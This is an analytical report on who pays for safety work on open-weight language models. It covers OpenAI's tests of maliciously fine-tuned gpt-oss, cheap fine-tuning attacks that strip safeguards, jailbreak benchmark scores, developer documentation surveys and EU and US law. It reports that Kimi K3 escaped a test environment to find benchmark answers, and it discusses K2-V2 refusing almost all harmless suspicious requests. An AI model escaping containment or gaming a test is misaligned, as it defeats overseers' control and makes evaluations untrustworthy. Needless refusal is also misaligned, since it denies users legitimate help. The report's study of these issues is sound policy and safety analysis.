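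Even test questions need experts to write them. For one of the biology tests used on gpt-oss, specialists with doctorates wrote down more than 100 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. OpenAI kept 52 of them, with three questions on each. Another 12 specialists, each with at least a year of laboratory experience, answered 52 of the questions so the company could compare the model with people. It also worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran four more tests. Wallace and colleagues don't say what any of this cost.

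Many of the earlier project's biology questions were expensive but poor tests of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that three language models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the four answer options alone, without seeing the questions. The researchers had to drop those 405, nearly a third of the set, to measure what their own models knew.

OpenAI's most unusual step was to test altered versions of gpt-oss, because ordinary tests measure a model as released and an attacker can change it first. OpenAI trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and kept both private. It assumed an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget of perhaps a million dollars or more, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

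Both altered versions of gpt-oss generally did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The biology version improved substantially, partly because it stopped refusing. The hacking version barely improved, and in simulated networks it completed none of the attacks without hints. Another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the results, and OpenAI published the weights.

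The price of such a test depends on which attacker the developer wants to rule out. The fine-tuning attacks in the EleutherAI experiment took 17 hours on two chips, or about $70 at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI imagined an attacker whose computing budget would be, at the low end, about a quarter of what it cost to train gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI hasn't published what it spent on its own test. A volunteer group could afford the cheaper test, which would show whether a hobbyist could undo its model's safeguards but not whether a government could.

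No amount of spending can make it certain that a model is safe, though. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Wallace and colleagues list several ways an attacker might do better than they did, including using more data and better tools. Their result shows what one skilled team could achieve in 2025, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods.

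### The public-good argument

Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's benefit leaves no less for anybody else. Street lighting is a common example. Many people think safety work on AI models is similar, and the argument has four steps:

1. Safety work mostly benefits people other than the developer.
2. The developer bears the cost.
3. The developer can't charge the people who benefit.
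4. Developers therefore do less safety work than would be best for everybody.

Suppose a safeguard costs *c* and lowers the probability of a disaster by *p*. The disaster would cause a total loss of *H* to everyone, and the developer would bear a share *s* of that loss through lost sales, damages or a ruined reputation.

Worth doing for society: c < p × H

Worth doing for the developer: c < s × p × H

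The filter for Apertus would cost an estimated $157,000. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, the filter is worthwhile for society if it lowers the probability of that disaster by more than about 0.016 percentage points. A developer that would bear 1% of the loss needs a reduction of about 1.6 points to recover the filter's cost. If the reduction is between those two figures, the filter would benefit society, but a developer thinking only about money would leave it out.

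The disaster and the 1% share are invented, and nobody knows *p* for a real filter. But the formula shows how each reply to the argument would have to work: reputation and liability would have to raise *s*, sharing methods would have to lower *c*, and public institutes would have to pay part of *c*.

### Who benefits

Some safety work benefits customers, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. A bank doesn't want its chatbot to insult people or invent facts, and Moonshot advertised that its new model made fewer false claims. Volunteers have a similar reason to do this work when they will use the model themselves. SpeakLeash's surveys, for example, served people who wanted a decent model in Polish.

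Work against biological weapons and hacking, by contrast, protects people who may never have used the model or heard of its developer. The first step of the argument is sound in this case for both companies and communities.

Not every restriction helps outsiders. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. If defenders gain more than attackers from a model that can find flaws, removing that ability makes people less safe. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term, which weakly supports Moonshot's cuts.

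The benefit also depends on what other developers do. An attacker who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro too weak can download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on the same test, so Moonshot's restraint protects people less than it would if DeepSeek had done the same. OpenAI used similar reasoning to support releasing gpt-oss, since comparable open models already existed. Every developer can make this argument for its next model, and Wallace and colleagues warn that open models could reach a high level of risk through a series of releases that each seem to add little.

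### Who bears the cost

Moonshot bore the burden of safety itself, doing the work and accepting the lower score. This was much less true of the EleutherAI experiment, to which a cloud company, a government institute, a fellowship and an earlier research project all contributed. Volunteers and nonprofits can ask for this kind of help more easily than a company with investors.

They also need it more, because some costs are the same for small models as for large ones. The $200,000 that the earlier project spent on data and questions is about 0.4% of the estimated computing cost of Llama 3.1 405B, 1.7% of the cost of Apertus 70B and nearly 40 times the cost of Puro-2B. A hobbyist who had to pay for an expert-made test would never train a model, but a model that costs $5,000 to train is unlikely to be dangerous enough to need one. The problem is harder for a group such as Covenant, whose contributors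 can pool enough computing for a 72-billion-parameter model but have no budget for biologists.

### Does safety pay for itself?

A closed-model company can include the cost of safety work in its prices. A company with an open-weight model can do so only for customers who use its own service, and those customers can switch to another host of the same model that charges less because it did none of the safety work.

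A company can also recover the cost of safety work by improving its reputation. Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from a test environment and went online to find the answers to a benchmark. Moonshot was also under pressure from the US government, which had accused it of using banned chips. Two months later, Moonshot announced that it had reduced its next model's hacking skills. It may well have had other reasons for doing so, but the announcement could have helped its reputation.

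But safety work helps a developer's reputation only if people notice it, and outsiders find it hard to tell good work from bad. As Maier points out, Moonshot's comparison with closed models rests on an in-house test that nobody else can check. A company that filters carelessly can make the same claim. If a model never causes harm, customers can't tell whether the developer was careful or lucky.

Liability could make up for this, since a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent harm even if nobody notices its efforts. But liability works only if a victim can trace the harm to one model and a court can make its developer pay. Both are harder when an attacker has removed the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

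Most volunteers in community projects have no sales to lose and few assets to pay damages from, so their *s* is close to zero. But many of them care about strangers, and so will act as if *s* were larger. EleutherAI developed a safeguard for other people's models, although the formula alone would predict that it never would.

One reason is that EleutherAI is now a research institute, and its funders pay for research such as new filtering methods. Running a known filter over another dataset is unlikely to earn a paper or a grant. Nonprofits may therefore be good at inventing safeguards but no better than companies at applying them.

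### Sharing methods and paying for them publicly

Once a safeguard exists, reusing it often costs very little. OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters on gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models, so another project can start from their work instead of spending $476,000 on its own experiments. If the organisers of a pooled training run chose a public dataset that was already filtered, every contributor would train on safer data at no extra cost.

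Running an already built filter costs a large project around 1% of its training budget. This low cost is a strong argument for filtering, and it is too small to explain why a developer would refuse. Developers are more likely to refuse because filtering can make a model lose skills and because the filter is hard to adapt to other languages and subjects.

Other kinds of safety work are harder to reuse. EleutherAI's team didn't publish the text it had removed, out of caution. Test questions lose their value when they become public, because they can end up in the next model's training data. Each test of an altered model applies only to that model. Even OpenAI, a very rich company, said it lacked the capacity to alter every rival model it wanted to compare with gpt-oss, and it left the comparison incomplete.

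Sharing can also encourage each developer to wait for somebody else to build a filter that everyone will get for free. Someone did pay for the biology filter, but nobody has published a comparable one for hacking. Moonshot worked on that problem alone and got a modest result.

Public institutes already pay for some of the testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested Kimi K3's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. NIST reports a score of 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, the most capable open model in this area in June. Britain's AI Security Institute recently estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

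Governments choose what to test based on their own concerns. An earlier NIST comparison that included Kimi K2 Thinking also gave models a "CCP alignment score", presumably for how closely their answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's line. That score may interest American officials, but it doesn't help a volunteer group decide whether its model is safe to release. The institutes also tend to focus on the most capable models, which mostly come from companies.

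Public testing of a finished model comes too late to filter its pretraining data. AISI did more to address this by working with EleutherAI on a filtering method that anyone can use before training a model. Developers still have to choose to use it and accept that their models will lack the knowledge it removes.

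## What developers report doing about safety

A developer can leave out a safeguard without telling anyone, and people who download the model may never notice. Most of what outsiders know about safety work on open models comes from technical reports and model cards, the short descriptions developers publish with the weights. Companies, institutes and pooled projects all write these documents, so readers can compare what they report.

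### Ten popular models

Casper and colleagues read the documents for ten widely used language models. They used Hugging Face's download figures for 15 October 2025 to find the ten most downloaded organisations that had released a general-purpose model that year, and chose the most popular model from each. They counted different sizes of a model as one if the sizes shared the same documents.

They looked for five measures that matter especially for open-weight models. Developers can choose training data with safety in mind, train the model to resist tampering, test deliberately altered versions, or release the model in stages, starting with limited access. Developers can also prepare for provenance tracking, which means recognising a model after other people have copied and changed it.

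Documents for six of the ten models mentioned choosing data for safety. IBM's Granite 3.3 documents had a section on it. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 each got a paragraph, and Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 got between one and three sentences. The subject didn't appear in the documents for DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE Deep, Z.AI's GLM-4.5 or LLaDA-8B, which comes from an academic group in China.

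Even six may be too high a count. Casper and colleagues note that some of the paragraph-length passages were about safety training at a later stage, rather than filtering the pretraining text, which is the safety measure that lasts best once others have the weights.

Only OpenAI reported testing altered versions of its model. None of the ten sets of documents mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance tracking.

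Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video models that earlier research had linked to deepfakes. Two had a few sentences of documentation on choosing data for safety, but none had any on the other four measures. These developers evidently did not explain more in response to known misuse.

### What a missing mention means

Casper and colleagues did not intend their results as a scorecard, and they stress that a developer may do safety work without writing about it. Z.AI's documents for GLM-4.5, for example, mentioned none of the five measures, yet the company later helped write a detailed framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. The survey can't show how much of that thinking already existed when Z.AI released GLM-4.5.

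Casper and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gaps: developers don't use these measures, they use them without saying so, or the measures don't work well enough yet. The third is plausible for tamper-resistant training. Researchers who invent a defence often report that it survives thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but when a different team attacks the best defences, they last for several hundred training steps. A developer could reasonably wait for something better. The third explanation doesn't apply to staged release, because it needs no new science.

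Casper and colleagues focused their survey on measures with special importance for open weights, so they didn't count ordinary refusal training, tests of the unaltered model or separate filter models. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish filter models that people can run alongside the companies' main models. A model with five gaps in the survey may still refuse most dangerous requests when someone uses it as released.

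The models were popular more than a year ago, and some companies have since done more on safety. Moonshot said in October 2026 that it had removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta kept Muse Spark on its own services for six months before publishing the weights, which amounts to a staged release whether or not Meta planned it as one.

The survey's main weakness for comparing funders is that its sample includes no community-funded models. Nine of the ten models come from companies and one comes from an academic group. Linåker and colleagues had the same problem with their list of heavily downloaded models.

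### The same questions for other developers

The table below compares two institution-funded models and one community-funded model with gpt-oss, the best-documented model in the survey. The Apertus entries cover both the original 2025 model and version 1.5. Where an entry is "None reported", the developer may have done the work without mentioning it.

| | Olmo 3 | Apertus | Covenant-72B | gpt-oss |
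|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Institution | Institution | Community | Corporate |
| Data filtering | Adult sites and private documents | Toxic text, personal data and sites that opted out | None reported | Some biology texts |
| Safety training | About 86,000 examples for the 32B Think model | Training on a published charter | None reported | Refusal training |
| Tests for harm | Ten public test sets | Public tests and manual tests in nine areas | None reported | Biology and hacking tests, including on altered versions |
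| Who did the tests | Ai2 | The project and outside evaluators | Nobody reported | OpenAI and SecureBio |
| Who decides on release | Ai2 | The universities and their researchers | Covenant AI | OpenAI, after an internal safety review |

Ai2's filters mainly protect privacy. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a blocklist to remove spam and adult sites from the web pages. Their data also included millions of PDFs, some of which were never meant for the public. They used one language model to check the first page of each PDF for information such as identity numbers or a named person's medical details, and another to identify the type of document. A conference paper with its authors' names and employers could stay, but a bank statement with the same information was removed. This process removed 4.9% of the PDFs that remained at that stage. None of these filters targets knowledge about weapons.

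Olmo's 86,000 safety examples also made up less than 4% of the 2.25 million examples that Ai2 used in the first stage of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues reused safety questions from an earlier Ai2 project and had DeepSeek R1 write the answers. R1 is one of the four models whose documents contain nothing about choosing data for safety, but Ai2 still found its answers good enough to train Olmo on.

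The Apertus team filtered toxic text and personal data out of the training data and used a training method that discourages the model from reciting its training text. According to *Apertus*, the method worked even for passages the model had seen 128 times. The team also wrote and published a charter of principles for the model's behaviour.

Xu and colleagues report that they manually tested version 1.5 in nine areas before release. These include chemical and biological weapons, hacking, child sexual abuse, health advice and false claims about private people. They added a training stage based on the charter for the 8-billion-parameter model, but not for the 70-billion-parameter model, which is presumably more capable.

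People who download Apertus 1.5 must first accept an acceptable use policy, and the team can send them updates afterwards. This partly addresses the recall problem because the developers have a list of people to warn, but the licence lets people pass copies to others who never signed up for updates.

The original Apertus came with a warning that it could produce toxic or otherwise unsafe text, and that people should use it "only [...] after extensive use-case alignment and additional testing." This leaves whoever deploys the model to pay for part of the safety work. A large hospital could perhaps afford the extra testing, but a small charity might not be able to.

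### What Covenant-72B's documents cover

Lidin and colleagues tested the base version of Covenant-72B on seven benchmarks and the chat version on thirteen. The benchmarks cover school science, mathematics, common sense, reasoning and following instructions, and none measures whether the model helps people do harm. The appendices deal with participation, the last phase of pretraining, model specifications, test settings and sample answers. Lidin and colleagues' card for the base model and Covenant AI's card for the chat version, *Covenant-72B-Chat*, give specifications and benchmark scores, but neither card has a section on safety or limitations.

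The closest thing to a discussion of risk is one of the sample answers, which includes a warning about malicious exploitation. The prompt was a request for four points on the benefits and risks of open-source AI.

The chat version scored 64.7% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions on things like length and format, while the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 40.7%. This makes it more useful, but a model that reliably follows instructions also needs some testing of what it will refuse.

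Covenant-72B may still have some safeguards that its developers didn't mention. Most of its pretraining text came from DCLM, a public collection. Ettinger and colleagues say their web filtering closely followed DCLM's, so DCLM may already have excluded some adult sites. The public conversations used to fine-tune Covenant may also have included refusals. If so, other people did that safety work before Covenant began.

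A user with a safety concern could write to someone on these projects. Covenant's technical report gives one author's email address, Olmo 3's gives an address for the whole project, and the Apertus reports name three project leads. These details don't show that anyone is responsible for replying.

### Documents that outsiders can check

A developer's description of how it filtered its training data is hard to check when the data is private. Casper and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that could one day let a developer prove it had left certain data out, but these methods need far too much computing for models with billions of weights.

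Fully open models are simpler to check. Ai2 publishes Olmo's training text and safety questions, so critics can search them for anything the filters missed. Xu and colleagues release the version of Apertus produced by each stage of post-training. Other researchers could test these versions to see which stages made the model refuse more or less.

An attacker who wants Apertus or Olmo without safety training doesn't need to remove it, because the developers also publish earlier versions that never had it. Accepting this risk for the sake of research is reasonable when a model is too weak to give serious help with a weapon, but it might not be for a much stronger model.

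### Ai2's tests of other developers' models

Outsiders can also test models themselves. Governments have mostly tested the strongest company models, such as Kimi K3, and some researchers are wary of testing models at all. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to people who test their models in good faith.

Ettinger and colleagues ran the same safety tests on Olmo and several rivals. Ai2 built Olmo and has an interest in how it performs, but had no part in building Gemma, Qwen or Apertus. The table gives some of the results, as percentages, for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

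| Test | Olmo 3.1 32B | Apertus 70B (2025) | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: safe responses to harmful requests | 96.0 | 84.4 | 77.3 | 71.4 |
| DoAnythingNow: refusals when told to ignore the rules | 85.2 | 43.6 | 87.7 | 30.7 |
| WildJailbreak: refusals of disguised harmful requests | 60.5 | 50.9 | 25.7 | 17.4 |
| WildJailbreak: answers to harmless requests that look suspicious | 98.8 | 93.7 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
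| StrongReject: resistance to known tricks | 91.7 | 81.2 | 86.9 | 84.6 |
| WMDP: wrong answers on biology, chemistry and hacking | 33.5 | 44.2 | 28.6 | 38.4 |

The two institution-funded models handled both plainly harmful requests and disguised ones better than either company model. Apertus did badly on DoAnythingNow, a set of prompts telling the model to behave as if it had no restrictions, but Gemma did worse. These results suggest that institutions, not just companies, can train a model to refuse.

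Olmo had an advantage on HarmBench, DoAnythingNow and WildJailbreak, however, because Ai2 used them during development and could adjust its training in response to the results. Ai2 also trained Olmo on other questions from the collection behind WildJailbreak, after removing ones that matched the test too closely. StrongReject is a fairer comparison because Ai2 did not use it during development. Olmo led Qwen 3 by 18.7 points on HarmBench but only 4.8 on StrongReject.

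An average safety score can be misleading too. K2-V2, a fully open model from the research group LLM360, had the best average among the reasoning models in Ai2's tests, at 88.5, compared with 83.6 for Olmo 3.1's reasoning version. K2-V2 refused 99.6% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, but it answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones that looked suspicious. Those harmless requests counted for a twelfth of the average, so refusing almost all of them lowered K2-V2's average by less than eight points, though it might make the model unusable for someone writing a crime novel.

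The scores also depend on the software classifiers that judge most of the answers. *Apertus* documents problems with existing safety tests, including a tool that wrongly marked a response as toxic. The scores describe the models as released, before anyone has fine-tuned them.

### Size, purpose and age

Differences between these models can have causes other than funding, and WMDP scores are the clearest example. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and counts a wrong answer as safe, so a model that has learned nothing about any subject can score well. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo got 45.5% of the questions wrong, and the 32-billion-parameter version got 33.5% wrong. The same institute built both in much the same way, but the larger one had learned more.

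A model's purpose also affects how often it refuses requests. Olmo 3.1 comes in two versions built on the same base model, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. On DoAnythingNow, the direct version refused 85.2% of the requests and the reasoning version 54.7%. Both versions had the same funder, and the difference of about 30 percentage points came from post-training.

Developers also have to choose between caution and helpfulness. After the first stage of post-training, the direct version of Olmo 3.1 refused 83.5% of the disguised harmful requests but answered only 86.9% of the harmless ones. The finished model refused 60.5% of the harmful requests and answered 98.8% of the harmless ones. Ai2 accepted answers to more harmful requests in return for fewer refusals of harmless ones. A company selling to banks or a volunteer group that dislikes refusals on principle might have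 chosen differently.

A newer model can score lower on safety than its predecessor. On HarmBench, Google's Gemma fell from 90.8% for Gemma 2 to 71.4% for Gemma 3, while Olmo improved from 89.0% for the previous generation to 96.0%. Ai2 also tested the 2025 version of Apertus, which its developers have since replaced.

Scores also vary widely among models with the same kind of funding. On DoAnythingNow, Olmo and Apertus, both from institutes, are more than 40 points apart, and Qwen and Gemma, both from companies, are 57 points apart. With so few models and so much variation, the results can show that institutes are able to do good safety work, but not that they usually do it better than companies.

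### Can volunteers keep up safety work?

Tan and colleagues write that volunteers and underfunded organisations "cannot reliably provide" the investment needed for safety work, by which they mean testing models by trying to break them, training them to behave well, and monitoring them for harm after release. The concern is sensible, but they cite no evidence for the claim, which also supports their case for public funding.

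Covenant-72B is the only community-funded model in the comparison and the only one whose developers reported no safety work. But a company, Covenant AI, was in charge of the model, so the lack of reported safety work is poor evidence of what volunteers would do if they were in charge.

Lack of money doesn't fully explain the silence either. The six public test sets that Ai2 used during development contain about 4,500 prompts, and free software can judge the answers. If running them took eight chips a day, it would cost $384 at $2 per chip-hour, or about $2,700 at the Amazon price used earlier for B200s. Covenant had already run thirteen other benchmarks on the same chat model. Lidin and colleagues could have added a basic safety test for very little money, so it seems more likely that safety wasn't a priority.

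Specialists who will test a model for free are hard to recruit. Covenant's technical report has nine authors, while Apertus 1.5 has a core team of 23 people, supported by dozens of other contributors and several institutions.

Volunteers have maintained some shared work for years. EleutherAI started its evaluation harness, a free program for running benchmarks, when it was still a volunteer group. Tan and colleagues themselves describe the program as a de facto industry standard. Covenant used it to test its model, and the Apertus team publishes its own version. People can use the harness to run any tests they supply, for safety or anything else. Its many users have a reason to help maintain it, which may be why it has lasted. Far fewer people are available to maintain a safety test for one particular model.

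Continuing to train a model costs more. The first release of Olmo's reasoning version had an average safety score of 68.8, about the same as Qwen 3's. After the three extra weeks of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, which cost roughly $226,000, the score rose to 83.6. The model also got better at mathematics and following instructions. It was still improving when Ettinger and colleagues ran out of computing resources and stopped. Few volunteer groups could have paid for those three weeks, so Tan and colleagues are probably right on this point.

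Institutes have trouble keeping teams together too. Ai2 lost much of the Olmo team to Microsoft. Of the 17 people in the first Apertus core team, only six were in the core team of version 1.5 a year later, and two more had become ordinary contributors. But Apertus kept its three leads, its universities and its supercomputer, and the new team published a broader set of manual tests. This suggests that safety work can survive when people leave, as long as an organisation remains to hire or train their replacements.

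Companies set a weaker example in monitoring for harm after release than in anything else on Tan and colleagues' list. None of the ten popular models in the survey, which include models from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had a reported method for recognising modified copies. Apertus's developers can at least contact the people who downloaded it.

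## What the law requires of companies and of volunteer projects

Most of the safety reporting described so far was voluntary. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have now made some of it compulsory, mainly for large models, and they measure size by the number of operations used in training. The prices below assume, as before, $2 per chip-hour and about 40% of an H100's peak speed.

| Training computing | Where | Legal status above this line | Price of reaching it | Models between this line and the next |
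|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU | Probably a general-purpose model | About $140,000 | BLOOM, Covenant-72B, Apertus 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU | Presumed to carry systemic risk | About $14 million | Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York | Frontier model | About $140 million | None of the models priced earlier |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just below the second threshold. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for its pretraining. Post-training compute also counts, and would take the model over the threshold if it added about 3% to that figure.

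### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

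A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model above that threshold isn't covered if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually capable model below it could still be covered. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold but raised it because its examples of models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research nonprofits, which it didn't think the Act should mainly cover.

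The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

An open-source release can remove the duties to provide both kinds of documentation and to appoint a representative. The copyright policy and the summary are still required, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what data it was trained on.

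Open-source models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP get no exemption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. If the developer gives the weights away, guarding against theft matters only until release. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but not that its safeguards make the model safe enough to leave the category. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

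The Act therefore doesn't require developers to test an exempt model below 10^25 FLOP for dangerous abilities unless the Commission designates it. Every community-funded model so far is exempt and below that threshold.

### How a developer loses the exemption

The exemption depends partly on the licence, which must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires very large users to ask for permission. Meta's Llama licence has such a permission requirement, and its licence for Muse Spark Open limits commercial use, so neither is likely to qualify. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, so BLOOM's list of prohibited uses might be acceptable.

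Earning money from the model can also end the exemption. The Commission's examples include charging businesses while academics use the model for free, and offering the model only on a website that charges for access or shows advertisements. But optional paid services are allowed, so Alibaba could rent computers to people who run a small Qwen model and still be exempt, as long as those people could run it elsewhere for free.

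The Commission treats a demand for personal data like a demand for money, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and makes no financial gain. This might affect Apertus, whose team can send updates to people who downloaded version 1.5. The team would have to be careful about using its contact list for anything else.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

People who adapt someone else's model usually don't become its provider. They do if they significantly change what the model can do or how risky it is, and the Commission's rough test is whether they used more than a third of the original training computing. For Covenant-72B the calculation is:

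4.75 × 10^23 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP

That would cost about $220,000. The fine-tuning attacks in EleutherAI's filtering experiment cost about $70 each, on smaller models, so a person could remove a model's safeguards while staying far below the threshold. The Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, because the one-third test is only indicative. For now, though, it expects few modifiers to become providers. Those who do generally have to document only their own changes, but if the original model carried systemic risk, they take on all the duties of a provider of such a model.

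### Fines and enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. For a nonprofit with an income of €1 million, the maximum is €15 million, or fifteen times its annual income. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum on such a nonprofit, but a small project isn't guaranteed a small fine.

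The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the changes include later deadlines for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The law firm DLA Piper says the rules for general-purpose models remain part of the framework.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, which Mätzler describes as less simple than their title suggests (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A unit this small will presumably concentrate on big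 companies, and a volunteer project may have duties that nobody checks for years.

Providers of models published before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. One of those models is BLOOM, whose volunteers finished their work in 2022. If the Act applies to it, Hugging Face, which coordinated the project, would be the obvious body to write the missing documents.

### California and New York

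The American state laws set a much higher computing threshold. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 210 times as many as Covenant-72B used. Their developers must publish basic information about each model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

Developers with revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

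Only these large developers face SB 53's civil penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of any such developer's revenue. If a pooled project with little revenue ever crossed the computing threshold, it would have duties under SB 53 but face no civil penalty for ignoring them. California's lawmakers wrote that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that new legislation might then be needed.

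New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Large developers will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

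The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert", so a volunteer group would not escape the law just because it is unincorporated. The bill exempts accredited universities in New York when they do academic research. It also makes large developers share the running costs of the state office that supervises them, a rare case of a law directly charging companies for safety oversight.

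### Liability for defective products

The AI Act's duties apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. A separate EU law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), deals with compensation. It counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

Injured people must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for property they use only for work or data they use even partly for work.

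The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, uploading software to an open repository isn't commercial in itself, and supply by a nonprofit in principle isn't either. Charging for software is commercial, and so is asking for personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility with other software. If a company builds volunteers' free software into its own product, injured people can claim against the company but not the volunteers.

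A company can therefore be exempt from the AI Act's documentation requirements and still be liable under the directive. Nvidia could qualify for that exemption by publishing a small enough Nemotron model under a suitable licence. But it publishes those models to help sell chips, so a court would probably treat the release as commercial. A licence that disclaims all liability wouldn't protect Nvidia, because the directive overrides such terms when someone is injured.

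Courts will have to decide how well the exclusion fits language models. The recitals describe free and open-source software as software whose source code people share openly. There is a good case that a fully open model such as Olmo meets that description, and a weaker one for a model released only as weights. The recitals also say that information is not a product. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the developer might argue that the harm came from information, and the victim that it came from defective software.

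Publicly funded products aren't always excluded either. The recitals treat some products as commercial even when public money pays for the service they are part of, so the universities behind Apertus can't assume they are safe from claims.

### Covenant-72B as a test case

Covenant-72B took about 4.75 × 10^23 FLOP to train, nearly five times the EU's first threshold and about a twentieth of the second. Training began on 12 September 2025, according to Templar, so the model doesn't qualify for the extra time the EU gives older models.

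| Rule | Does it apply to Covenant-72B? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose duties | Probably | A finding that the release was not commercial |
| AI Act, open-source exemption | Perhaps | How complete the published information is |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | No | A decision by the Commission to designate the model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Nothing likely; the model is far too small |
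| Product liability directive | No, since Covenant published it in March 2026 | A court treating a later version as a new product |

The provider is probably Covenant AI. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a collaborative or consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually the group's coordinator, though it may be the group itself. Covenant made the main decisions and published the result under its own name, while the miners only supplied computing power. Hugging Face only hosts the files, and the Commission treats the uploader, not the host, as the provider. Two of the technical report's nine authors work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, but writing a report about a model doesn't make an institute its provider.

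The Block calls Covenant AI a company, but to fine it, officials would need to find the registered company behind the name, the country it is in and any money it has left.

The Act may not cover the release at all. A model is on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include supplying it for free. The Commission lists uploading to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, but doesn't explain when an upload by unpaid volunteers would be commercial. A group with no income could make a good argument that the Act doesn't apply to it.

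Covenant would find that harder because of its tokens. Bittensor allocates 18% of a subnet's new tokens to its owner, 41% to miners, and 41% to validators and the people who back them. Covenant ran Subnet 3, so it presumably received the owner's share, and its founder has described newly issued tokens as the team's income. A company that earns its income by running a training project appears to be engaged in a commercial activity.

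But the tokens might not count as money earned from the model, which is a separate test for the open-source exemption. The Commission's examples all involve people giving something in return for the model or for services they need to use it. Nobody has to buy TAO to download Covenant-72B. The network paid for the training, and users got the weights for free under the Apache licence, which allows nearly any use. The exemption probably still applies under the wording of the guidelines.

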